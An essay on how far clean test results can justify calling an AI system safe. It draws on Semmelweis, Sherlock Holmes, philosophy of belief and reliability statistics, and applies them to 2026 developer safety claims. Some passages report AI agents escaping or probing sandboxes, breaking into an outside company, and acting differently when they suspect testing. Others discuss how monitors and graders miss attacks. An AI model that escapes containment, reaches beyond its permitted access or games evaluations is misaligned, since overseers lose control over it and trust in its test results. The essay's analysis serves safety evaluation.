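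The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second, and women were admitted to one or the other depending on the day they arrived. Childbed fever, almost always fatal, was much more common in the first clinic. Semmelweis, in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861, excerpts reprinted 2008), counted 1,989 deaths among 20,042 births in the first clinic from 1841 to 1846, compared with 691 among 17,791 in the second.

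Overcrowding could not explain the difference, because the second clinic was more crowded. Nor could the weather, which was the same for both. Another theory was that a priest frightened the women by walking through the first clinic on his way to the dying, so Semmelweis had him take a different route. He also had the women give birth lying on their sides, as they did in the second clinic. Neither change reduced the deaths.

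In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed the same damage as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Medical students came to the first clinic after dissecting corpses, which midwives did not do. Semmelweis concluded that the students carried "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and in mid-May he made everyone wash in a chlorine solution before examining patients.

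The death rates in the table come from Semmelweis's own figures, Bird, and *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025).

| Period | First clinic (students) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846, before chlorine washing | 9.92% | 3.88% |
| June–December 1847, after washing began | 3.04% | 0.97% (whole year) |
| 1848, washing all year | 1.27% | 1.33% |
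| 1847–1858 | 3.57% | 3.05% |

Bird separates two claims that Semmelweis treated as one. The first is that the students infected the women with something on their hands that washing removed. The second is that it was matter from corpses. The evidence established that the first claim explained the difference between the clinics, but it gave only limited support to the second, which was strictly false. About thirty years later, Louis Pasteur grew the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes* from the blood of a woman with the disease.

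Elimination alone did not establish even the first claim. Bird concedes that Semmelweis's list may have left out possible causes that differed between the clinics. Ruling out the other causes on the list made the students' hands the likely cause, and Semmelweis then confirmed it by changing that one factor and keeping everything else the same. Bird counts this as a special case of Holmesian inference, because a well-controlled intervention rules out all the other explanations at once, including any that nobody has listed.

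The monthly figures make the case stronger. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022) reports that the death rate in the first clinic fell from 11.3% to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847. Another doctor held Semmelweis's post during those months, and that doctor and his students rarely attended autopsies, so the fall does not count against Semmelweis, even though it came before anyone washed with chlorine. In April 1847, Semmelweis's first full month back, the rate was 18.3%. From June 1847 to February 1849, with chlorine washing, it was 2.0%.

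The data have weaknesses. Healthier women tried to avoid the first clinic, and in bad periods before the washing began, the clinic transferred sick patients to other wards, where their deaths were not included in its figures. Stang and colleagues calculate that hidden transfers could explain the improvement between 1846 and 1848 only if the clinic had sent away another 360 women who later died, eight times the 45 deaths it recorded in 1848. They consider this unrealistic.

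Death rates before and after washing cannot distinguish cadaverous particles from anything else that students pick up at autopsies and chlorine removes. Bird's cautious conclusion is therefore better than that of a statistical review, *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on*, which takes the figures to support the theory of cadaverous particles itself.

### Premature closure

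Doctors call it premature closure when someone stops looking for other explanations because one already seems to fit. Semmelweis made this mistake in the first months of his success. From June to August 1847, only 14 of the 782 women who gave birth in the first clinic died. He was confident that the danger came from corpses, so he thought a single chlorine wash on entering the labour room was enough, and the examiners used soap and water between patients.

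In October a woman with cancer of the uterus was in the bed where the examiners began their rounds. They examined her, washed with soap and then examined the other women. Of the twelve women then giving birth, eleven died. Semmelweis concluded that decaying matter from a living patient could also cause the disease, and from then on he required a chlorine wash after any examination that might have contaminated the hands.

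Semmelweis's results showed that something on the students' hands was causing deaths and that chlorine removed it. They never supported the assumption that soap was enough between patients. Someone who believed only what the results showed would have had good reason to use chlorine before every examination. The extra detail in Semmelweis's theory led him to take a weaker precaution.

Lynøe and colleagues argue that this early version of the theory also damaged its reception. A supporter published the results in late 1847, when the average death rate since June was still 3.04%. A professor in Copenhagen dismissed the figures as statistical fluctuation, and Semmelweis's own superior attributed them to natural variation. The much better figures for 1848 were not published until 1861.

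Semmelweis's safeguard worked well for three months while the theory behind it was wrong, and the results from those months did not reveal the error. A developer could make a similar mistake if it retrained a system, saw clean results, and decided that its theory of why the training had worked justified less monitoring. However, one case cannot show how often investigators stop too early, and much of what we know about this case comes from Semmelweis himself.

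### Suspects and flaws

Conan Doyle's story *Silver Blaze* shows how a detective's problem differs from an evaluator's. A racehorse disappears from its stable on the night its trainer, John Straker, dies on the moor, apparently murdered. Holmes first suspects Fitzroy Simpson, a stranger. He clears Simpson because whoever drugged the stable-boy hid the opium in a curry, and a stranger could not have arranged for the household to eat curry that night. Only Straker and his wife could have chosen the dish.

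Holmes quickly narrowed many suspects to two because few people had access to the kitchen. But the list of possible murderers did not include the killer, which was the horse. Straker had taken it out to lame it secretly, and it kicked him in the head.

Even when the science goes well, researchers have trouble being sure they have listed every possible explanation. Bird's other medical example is AIDS, which doctors found in haemophiliacs and transfusion recipients in 1982. This ruled out explanations based on recreational drugs or a very active sex life. The haemophiliacs had used a clotting agent that manufacturers filter, and filtering removes bacteria, so a virus was the obvious remaining candidate. Bird denies that researchers knew yet that a virus was responsible, because other agents can also pass through a filter, and research on one possible kind, the infectious proteins called prions,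 had only just begun. In his view, the question was settled when Luc Montagnier isolated a particular virus in 1983. Evaluators can't do the same for safety, because safety is the absence of serious flaws and there is nothing to isolate.

A murder investigation also begins with a body, which clearly needs an explanation, whereas a clean test result is the absence of an event and sometimes has no particular explanation. Bird imagines a lecture audience in which 16% of people are left-handed, compared with about 12% of the population. The difference may be due to chance alone. Tests can likewise miss a rare flaw by luck, in which case Bird's first premise is false.

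A detective who proves that one person committed a murder alone has cleared every other suspect, but an AI system can have many flaws at once. A tester who finds and fixes one flaw has learned little about whether there are others, so to establish safety by elimination, she has to rule out every possible flaw. Suppose there are twenty independent kinds of serious flaw, and testing has reduced the probability of each to 1%. The probability that the system has none of them is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

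Holmes also has an author who makes sure he is right. He guesses that Straker practised his operation on the sheep near the stable, asks whether anything is wrong with them, and learns that three have gone lame. He admits that the guess was "a very long shot". Later a dressmaker identifies Straker from a photograph, which confirms that he was leading a double life.

A safety claim receives no such confirmation, because it is about what a system will do in the future. Even a correct explanation of the past may not be enough to predict the future. After Semmelweis left Vienna, the first clinic kept the rule about chlorine washing in principle but followed it half-heartedly. Lynøe and colleagues report that the clinic's death rate reached 9.1% in 1854.

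### The dog that did not bark

In the Sherlock Holmes story *Silver Blaze*, someone enters a stable at night and leads out a horse, but the dog doesn't bark enough to wake the two lads sleeping in the loft. Holmes infers from this that the dog knew the visitor well.

The dog's silence is evidence of a familiar visitor only if the dog would probably have barked at a stranger. Suppose it barks at strangers nine times out of ten and at people it knows one time in ten. It then stays silent for 90% of familiar visitors and 10% of strangers, so silence is nine times as likely with a familiar visitor. If it barked at only two strangers in ten, it would stay silent for 80% of them, and Holmes would learn almost nothing from its silence.

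Holmes also had to infer the dog's silence from the fact that the lads had not woken up. If a bark would wake them half the time, then even with the better guard dog, the probability of an undisturbed night is 0.95 with a familiar visitor and 0.55 with a stranger, a ratio of only about 1.7.

A test reveals a flaw only if the flaw produces bad behaviour during the test and a monitor or grader notices it. Developers can check the monitor by planting examples of bad behaviour and counting how many it catches. It is harder to check whether a flaw would show up during the test. For example, Sol's attacks are limited evidence that the honeypot would tempt Astra, because related models can behave differently. A clean result is weak evidence without some reason to think the test is severe, meaning that it would very probably have revealed a flaw if there were one.

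In "Silver Blaze," Holmes knew that a horse was missing as well as that the dog had stayed quiet. If he had known only that the stable lads slept through the night, the best explanation would have been that nobody came. That would have been false, because the horse's trainer, Straker, came, and the dog had no reason to bark at him. An evaluator who knows only that her tests found no problems is in this weaker position, because she doesn't know whether there is a problem that the tests missed.

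### Investigating an incident

The detective's method is much better suited to finding out why an AI system has already done something harmful, as in the AI incidents of 2026, because there is a definite event to explain. If the developer kept good logs, investigators can see which tools and permissions the system used and rule out some possible causes. They can then rerun the task and change one thing at a time, as Semmelweis did with the priest, the women's position and the students' hands.

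Such changes do not always refute a hypothesis conclusively. The philosopher Alex Broadbent objected to Bird that the priest might still have been to blame after Semmelweis rerouted him. His effect on the women might have been delayed, or his sudden absence might have alarmed them as much as his presence had. Bird thinks the change did refute the hypothesis. Investigators of an AI incident can often deal with this kind of doubt by restoring the original condition and running the task many more times, which Semmelweis could hardly do with patients. But they need to check that the harmful behaviour still occurs under the original conditions, since a system might behave differently in a reconstruction.

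The investigators' conclusion should also be no more specific than their evidence supports. Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox, the isolated environment it is supposed to work in, through a network connection that someone left open. The investigators close the connection and rerun the task a hundred times, and the agent never escapes again. This is good evidence that the open connection made the escape possible. They still do not know whether the agent would use another way out if it found one. To learn that, they would have to rerun the task with other ways out available.

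## How sure must one be before calling a system safe?

An evaluator who weighs the rival explanations of a clean result ends up with a credence, such as the 79% in the five-explanation example above. Developers rarely publish a credence and instead announce that the system is safe enough to release. Someone has to decide that the credence is high enough to justify that announcement, and philosophers disagree about what that decision involves.

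### Belief as high credence

On the simplest view, to believe something is to have a high enough credence in it. The philosopher Richard Foley called this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke, who thought that the strength of a belief should match the strength of the evidence. If the threshold is t, a person should believe X exactly when P(X) is at least t. The evaluator should believe that her system is safe if t is 0.75, but not if t is 0.90. Philosophers disagree about the value of t and about whether it is the same in every context.

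Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 is a problem for any threshold below 1. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, and the threshold t is 0.99. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so you should believe that it will lose, and likewise for every other ticket. If you may combine your beliefs, you should also believe that all the tickets will lose, but you know that one will win. Raising t to 0.9999 doesn't avoid the paradox, because the same argument applies to a larger lottery.

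A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose a company gives an agent a million tasks, and on each one the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking an outside system. The company can be 99.999% confident that any given task will go well, but it should still expect about ten attacks. This is one reason to include a failure rate in a safety claim, so that the claim covers the whole deployment rather than a single task.

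In David Makinson's preface paradox (1965), an author believes every sentence in her book because she checked each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. Each of her beliefs is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. A safety document with 200 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, has only a 13% chance of being entirely correct.

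Defenders of the Lockean thesis usually respond by giving up the rule that someone who believes each of several claims should also believe that they are all true. They can then believe each sentence in the book without believing the whole book. But a safety argument with several steps needs every step to be true, and without the rule, believing each step separately isn't enough to justify believing them all together. Anyone making such an argument has to work out the probability that all the steps are true.

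### Credence that stays high

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, which he set out in 2014, keeps the rule. He holds that a belief is a credence that would stay high as new evidence came in. More exactly, with a threshold r of at least one half,

$$\text{Bel}(X) \iff P(X \mid Y) > r \ \text{ for every } Y \text{ compatible with what the person believes}$$

where Y is any possible piece of evidence with a probability above zero. In the lottery, your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. If you learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, it would fall to 0.5. It is high but not stable, so you should not believe that ticket 1 will lose, and the paradox cannot start.

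Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 0.95 that a system is safe, but all her results came from one automated grader, which she thinks has an 8% chance of having been broken. Her credence would be 0.998 if she learned that the grader was working and 0.40 if she learned that it was broken. A colleague also has a credence of 0.95, but he used several independent graders, and learning that one of them was broken would lower his credence to 0.90.

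The Lockean thesis treats these two people alike. On Leitgeb's account, with r at one half, the first evaluator can believe that the system is safe only if she also believes that the grader worked, an assumption she might otherwise have left unstated.

Stability matters for a safety claim because people keep relying on it for months after the tests. Customers connect the system to their own software, and the developer may use it to build the next one. If the developer's confidence would collapse after one bad report about a grader, the claim is a weaker basis for these uses than a credence of 0.95 suggests.

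The theory has a weakness that matters here too, which is that whether a credence counts as stable depends on how finely you divide up the possibilities. If you distinguish only between "my ticket wins" and "my ticket loses", your belief that it will lose is stable. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, argues that the theory therefore can't explain why we shouldn't believe that a lottery ticket will lose, or believe anything on purely statistical grounds. For example, we shouldn't believe that a company's bus caused a particular accident just because the company owns most of the buses in town. Leitgeb could add a rule against such beliefs, but then the rule, rather than stability, would explain why we shouldn't hold them.

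Likewise, if an evaluator considers only "safe" and "unsafe", stability is automatic. The theory is useful to her only if she includes the discoveries that would lower her confidence, such as finding that a grader is broken.

### The argument from inductive risk

So far the threshold has been a matter of evidence alone. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot set it without making ethical judgments. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk:

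1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make ethical judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would want to be much surer about the drug, since a mistake could kill people.

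Richard Jeffrey denied the first premise. He argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. He pointed out that people use the same hypothesis for many purposes, and a mistake is more serious in some than in others, so no single degree of seriousness could set the threshold. An evaluator deciding whether a model is "safe" faces the same problem, because one customer will use it to summarise meetings and another to manage a hospital's network.

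Rudner had anticipated this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.79 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.79 is the right figure, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. His reply is not very convincing because, as Jeffrey said, having a credence of 0.79 is different from accepting a claim about that credence.

Heather Douglas gave a better answer in 2000. She described studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about which growths on slides of the rats' livers were malignant. Counting borderline growths as malignant produces more false alarms, while counting them as benign misses more cancers. Someone has to make that choice before there is any probability to report. Similarly, someone had to decide how far a model must go in OpenAI's honeypot test before its behaviour counted as a substantial attack.

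Even a scientist with a precise credence has to express it in a form other people can use. Katie Steele makes this point about government advisers in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*. If an adviser has to choose between "likely" and "very likely", and her credence falls between them, she has to consider whether overstating or understating her confidence would be worse.

These replies show that Jeffrey's division of labour can't be complete, but an evaluator can still get closer to it. If she reports a credence of 0.79 and explains how she classified the borderline cases, a hospital can apply its own threshold. It can't do that if she reports only that the system is safe, because she has then already chosen a threshold for everyone.

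Some philosophers still reject Rudner's conclusion. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Tobias Henschen defends Jeffrey and an objection by Isaac Levi. Levi thought the argument confuses deciding how to act, which requires value judgments, with deciding what to believe, which does not.

### Do the stakes affect belief, or only action?

Levi's distinction also has opponents. Suppose Hannah is driving past her bank on a Friday and sees a long queue. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago and decides to come back tomorrow. If little depends on whether she is right, most people would say she knows the bank will be open. Now suppose an important payment will fail unless she deposits a cheque by Saturday. Many people would say she doesn't know and ought to check, although her evidence is the same.

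Jason Stanley used this pair of cases in 2005 to argue that what is at stake for a person affects what she knows. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath had argued in 2002 that the stakes affect whether her beliefs are justified. Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment. The main argument for it is that if you are justified in believing something, you should be able to act on it. Hannah cannot reasonably act as if the bank will be open when so much depends on it, so she is not justified in believing that it will be.

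The opposing view is that the stakes affect only what Hannah should do. She can be justified in believing that the bank will be open and still have reason to check, because checking takes little effort and being wrong would be expensive. Supporters of this view find it odd that learning about a payment could make her belief unjustified, since the payment has no bearing on the bank's opening hours.

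The same oddity arises in AI safety. When OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, it reduced the harm a mistake could do. If stakes affect justification, such a restriction could make it reasonable to believe a model is safe even though no one has learned anything new about how it behaves. It seems clearer to say that OpenAI changed what it was releasing, and so needed to establish a different, weaker safety claim.

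The dispute makes little difference to the release decision, because both sides would tell a developer who is only 79% confident that a system is safe not to release it if it could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about whether the developer may still call the system safe. The opposing view, which allows this, is dangerous in practice because readers with more to lose may take the word "safe" as permission to rely on the system.

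Believing a claim is different from accepting it, which means using it as a basis for action in a given setting, whether or not one believes it. In Michael Bratman's example, a person planning a construction project takes it for granted that the cost will be at the top of the estimated range. She does this to be sure of having enough money, not because she believes it, and she would use a different figure if she were betting on the cost with a friend.

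Developers sometimes accept that a model has a dangerous capability, meaning that they act as if it does, without being sure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it wrote in the system card that it treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, and it deployed the model with extra safeguards for that reason. Acceptance can also be dangerous, as when a developer under commercial pressure acts as if its system is safe while privately thinking that this is only fairly likely.

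### When release is worth the risk

The credence a developer needs before acting on a safety claim depends on what it could gain and lose. Suppose that releasing a safe system gains B, releasing an unsafe one loses L, and holding the system back gains and loses nothing. If the credence in safety is p, the expected value of release is

$$pB - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

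| Loss from an unsafe release, compared with the gain from a safe one | Credence in safety needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3.7 times | 79% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |
| 9,999 times | 99.99% |

The evaluator's 79% credence therefore justifies release only if the loss is less than about 3.7 times the gain. That might be true of a system that recommends films, but it is hard to believe of a model that can break into well-protected computers. Even the most favourable further evidence in the earlier example, which raised the credence to almost 98%, would justify release only if the loss were less than about 40 times the gain.

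The formula leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose p is 0.95 and L is 10 times B, so p exceeds the threshold of about 91%. Releasing now has an expected value of 0.95B − 0.50B, or 0.45B. But suppose one more test would catch 80% of unsafe systems and pass every safe one. Releasing only after a pass raises the expected value to 0.95B − 0.10B, or 0.85B. Even though releasing now is worthwhile, the developer should wait unless the delay would reduce the expected value by more than 0.40B.

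Developers have sometimes accepted delays for the sake of safety. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, an article about the company, chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. He called this a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

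Developers also have options between releasing a system and holding it back. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to an internal model that could work alone for very long periods, and monitored what it did. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the earlier tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. A trial like this has a smaller L than a full release, which lowers the threshold, and it produces evidence about real use. But it exposes some people to the risk before the developer has that evidence.

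Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the formula. A developer can withdraw a model that gives bad advice, but it can't recall a stolen copy or undo a death. One can try to account for this by making L very large, but an irreversible loss also removes the chance to learn from the mistake. Estimates of L for a catastrophe are also so uncertain that two reasonable people could arrive at thresholds of 99% and 99.9999%.

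The person who chooses the threshold might not bear the loss. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Suppose L is 99 times B, but only a tenth of the loss falls on the developer. The developer's threshold is then 9.9 / 10.9, or about 91%, while the threshold for everyone together is 99%. A developer acting rationally in its own interest can therefore release systems that the rest of us should not want released.

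So it matters who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All three are part of OpenAI. This arrangement is a little like Jeffrey's division between scientists and decision-makers, but the advisers recommend safeguards instead of reporting a probability, so they have already judged how much risk is tolerable.

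### How developers state their standards

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, though it had not established this. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. In the terms above, OpenAI accepted that Astra was dangerous without yet believing it.

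This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the system is safe, which is right when L is large. If the harm from an unsafe release would be 99 times the gain from a safe one, a credence in danger of just over 1% justifies holding back. Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" is too strict a standard, because no test can completely rule out a capability. OpenAI must have had some probability in mind that was small enough to ignore, but the announcement doesn't give it.

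By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence from testing Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model had found and used two further flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

The word "sufficiently" raises Rudner's problem. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and refusals are only one of several layers of protection. But a reader cannot tell whether 85% would also have been sufficient. OpenAI was cautious in judging whether Astra might be dangerous, but less explicit about what would make it safe enough.

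Anthropic rates risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned autonomous actions by the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In September, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised it to "low", explaining that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company more uncertain. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later with the same rating.

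Uncertainty alone can be a good reason to raise an estimate of risk. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, then decides it is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. One figure is ten times higher than the original estimate and the other is ten times lower, but their average is about 1 in 2,000, which is five times the original estimate.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its rating changed by this much, because "low" and "very low" have no published boundaries. The change also had no visible effect on the decision to release the new models. If "very low" was the standard, Anthropic should have held them back. If "low" was always good enough, it would be useful to know which rating would rule out a release.

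Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses similar words for the individual steps of its argument. It claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this claim with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests, each of which makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

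Several pieces of weak evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but how strong depends on how independent they are. Suppose we start with even odds that a system has hidden misalignment, and each of four lines of evidence is three times as likely if it doesn't as if it does. If the four are independent, the probability of hidden misalignment falls to about 1%. If they all share one blind spot, so that the last three add nothing to the first, it falls only to 25%.

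Outside reviewers have not always agreed with the ratings. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The conditions of such reviews also affect how much they can show. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

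The rating was still "low" when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, across more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic admits makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The rating does not show how much weight Anthropic gave each finding.

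Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about the biological tests. Graders estimated that expert teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to get the same results without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided the model was still below its next threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. If nobody fixes that number in advance, each small increase can seem acceptable because the new result is only a little worse than the previous one.

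### A numerical standard

Aviation regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure in advance. In Europe and the United States, the makers of large airliners must show that any catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems is "extremely improbable". In their guidance, the regulators interpret this as an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The makers must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, would cause a catastrophe.

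Regulators derived the figure from past accident rates. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these were due to the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

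Rudner's argument still applies to this standard, since somebody had to decide that the historical accident rate was tolerable. But public authorities made that judgment openly, before any particular manufacturer had a finished aircraft to sell. Unlike a rating of "low", the standard also specifies the event, the exposure and the rate.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, is safety-critical in some uses by the ordinary engineering definition, because its failure could kill people or seriously damage property. OpenAI has adopted the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument used in safety-critical industries. But in September 2026 it called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI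 plans to make training AI models safer*.

An AI developer could not simply adopt the one-in-a-billion figure. It is a failure rate, whereas p in the release formula is the credence that the true rate is below the limit in the safety claim. A developer would need to choose both the limit and the required credence, for example by requiring 99% confidence that an agent attacks outside systems in fewer than one in a million tasks.

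The aviation figure also works best for parts that wear out or break at random, because engineers can measure how often each part fails and calculate how often several will fail together. For design errors in software, regulators require a strict development process, with more demanding checks on software whose failure would be more dangerous, rather than a calculated probability of error. An AI system's tendency to attack the wrong target is much more like a design error than a worn-out part, so even in aviation the one-in-a-billion figure would not directly cover it.

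## How much can a run of clean tests show?

Suppose a developer requires 99% confidence that an agent attacks outside systems in fewer than one in a million tasks. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the developer would need a run of about 4.6 million clean tests.

### The rule of three

Let p be the rate at which a system fails and n the number of tests. Each test has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run becomes less likely as p rises. To find the highest failure rate that the results leave reasonably open, we ask at what rate a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

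$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten thousand clean tests therefore can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

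| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Failures at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 every three years |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their new keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 patients and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 3%, which is not very reassuring for a routine operation.

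The rule gives an upper limit, which can mislead people who treat it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of these limits gives an even more pessimistic result. For example, suppose a developer looks for ten kinds of failure in the same 10,000 tests and finds none. Adding the ten limits gives 0.3%, but the limit for all ten together is still 0.03%, because the tests contained no failures of any kind.

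### The Bayesian counterpart

"95% confidence" here means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. To reach a credence that the rate is below the limit, an evaluator also needs a prior, meaning her credences about the failure rate before the tests.

The simplest assumption is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m uses will also be clean is then

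$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

If m equals n, this is just over one half, so a clean run of any length has only about a 50% chance of continuing for as long again. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability of getting through a day of a million uses without a failure is about 1%.

The uniform prior treats a 90% failure rate as being as likely as a 10% one, which nobody really believes about a system its developer is about to release. This prior is supposed to represent ignorance, but so are others, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that they can give conflicting advice when no failures have occurred. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. After 10,000 clean tests, it puts the chance of another clean run of the same length at about 71% instead of 50%, and the chance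 of a clean day of a million uses at about 10% instead of 1%. Under either prior, 10,000 clean tests are too few for a system with a million daily uses.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 applied this reasoning to the software that flies aircraft and shuts down reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, measured testing in hours. An observer with no useful prior beliefs who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failing should expect it to survive another t hours with probability

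$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

This again gives a 50:50 chance of another clean run as long as the first. An observer would have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it will do so for another billion.

An observer who starts with strong beliefs needs less testing, but her conclusion then rests mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini imagine someone who wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but who has tested it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, a thousand hours without failure bring her to 50% only if she already gave the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before she tested it.

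She might base such a belief on the developer's record. If a company has used the same method for n products and all of them turned out well, the uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. After five successes this is 6/7, or about 86%. This calculation assumes that the new product is the same kind of thing as the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. There is also no good measure of how similar two generations of AI models are, though developers often compare them in their safety arguments.

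Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to calculate that finding the last fault engineers would need to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that another long run without failures seems to be the only way to be confident that the repair has not done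 so. Similarly, when a developer retrains a model after a bad result, the clean tests of the old version may not apply to the new one.

Engineers also can't simply combine several less reliable programs to get a highly reliable one. Three monitors that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in a million, but only if their mistakes were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI monitors built from similar models might well miss the same attacks too.

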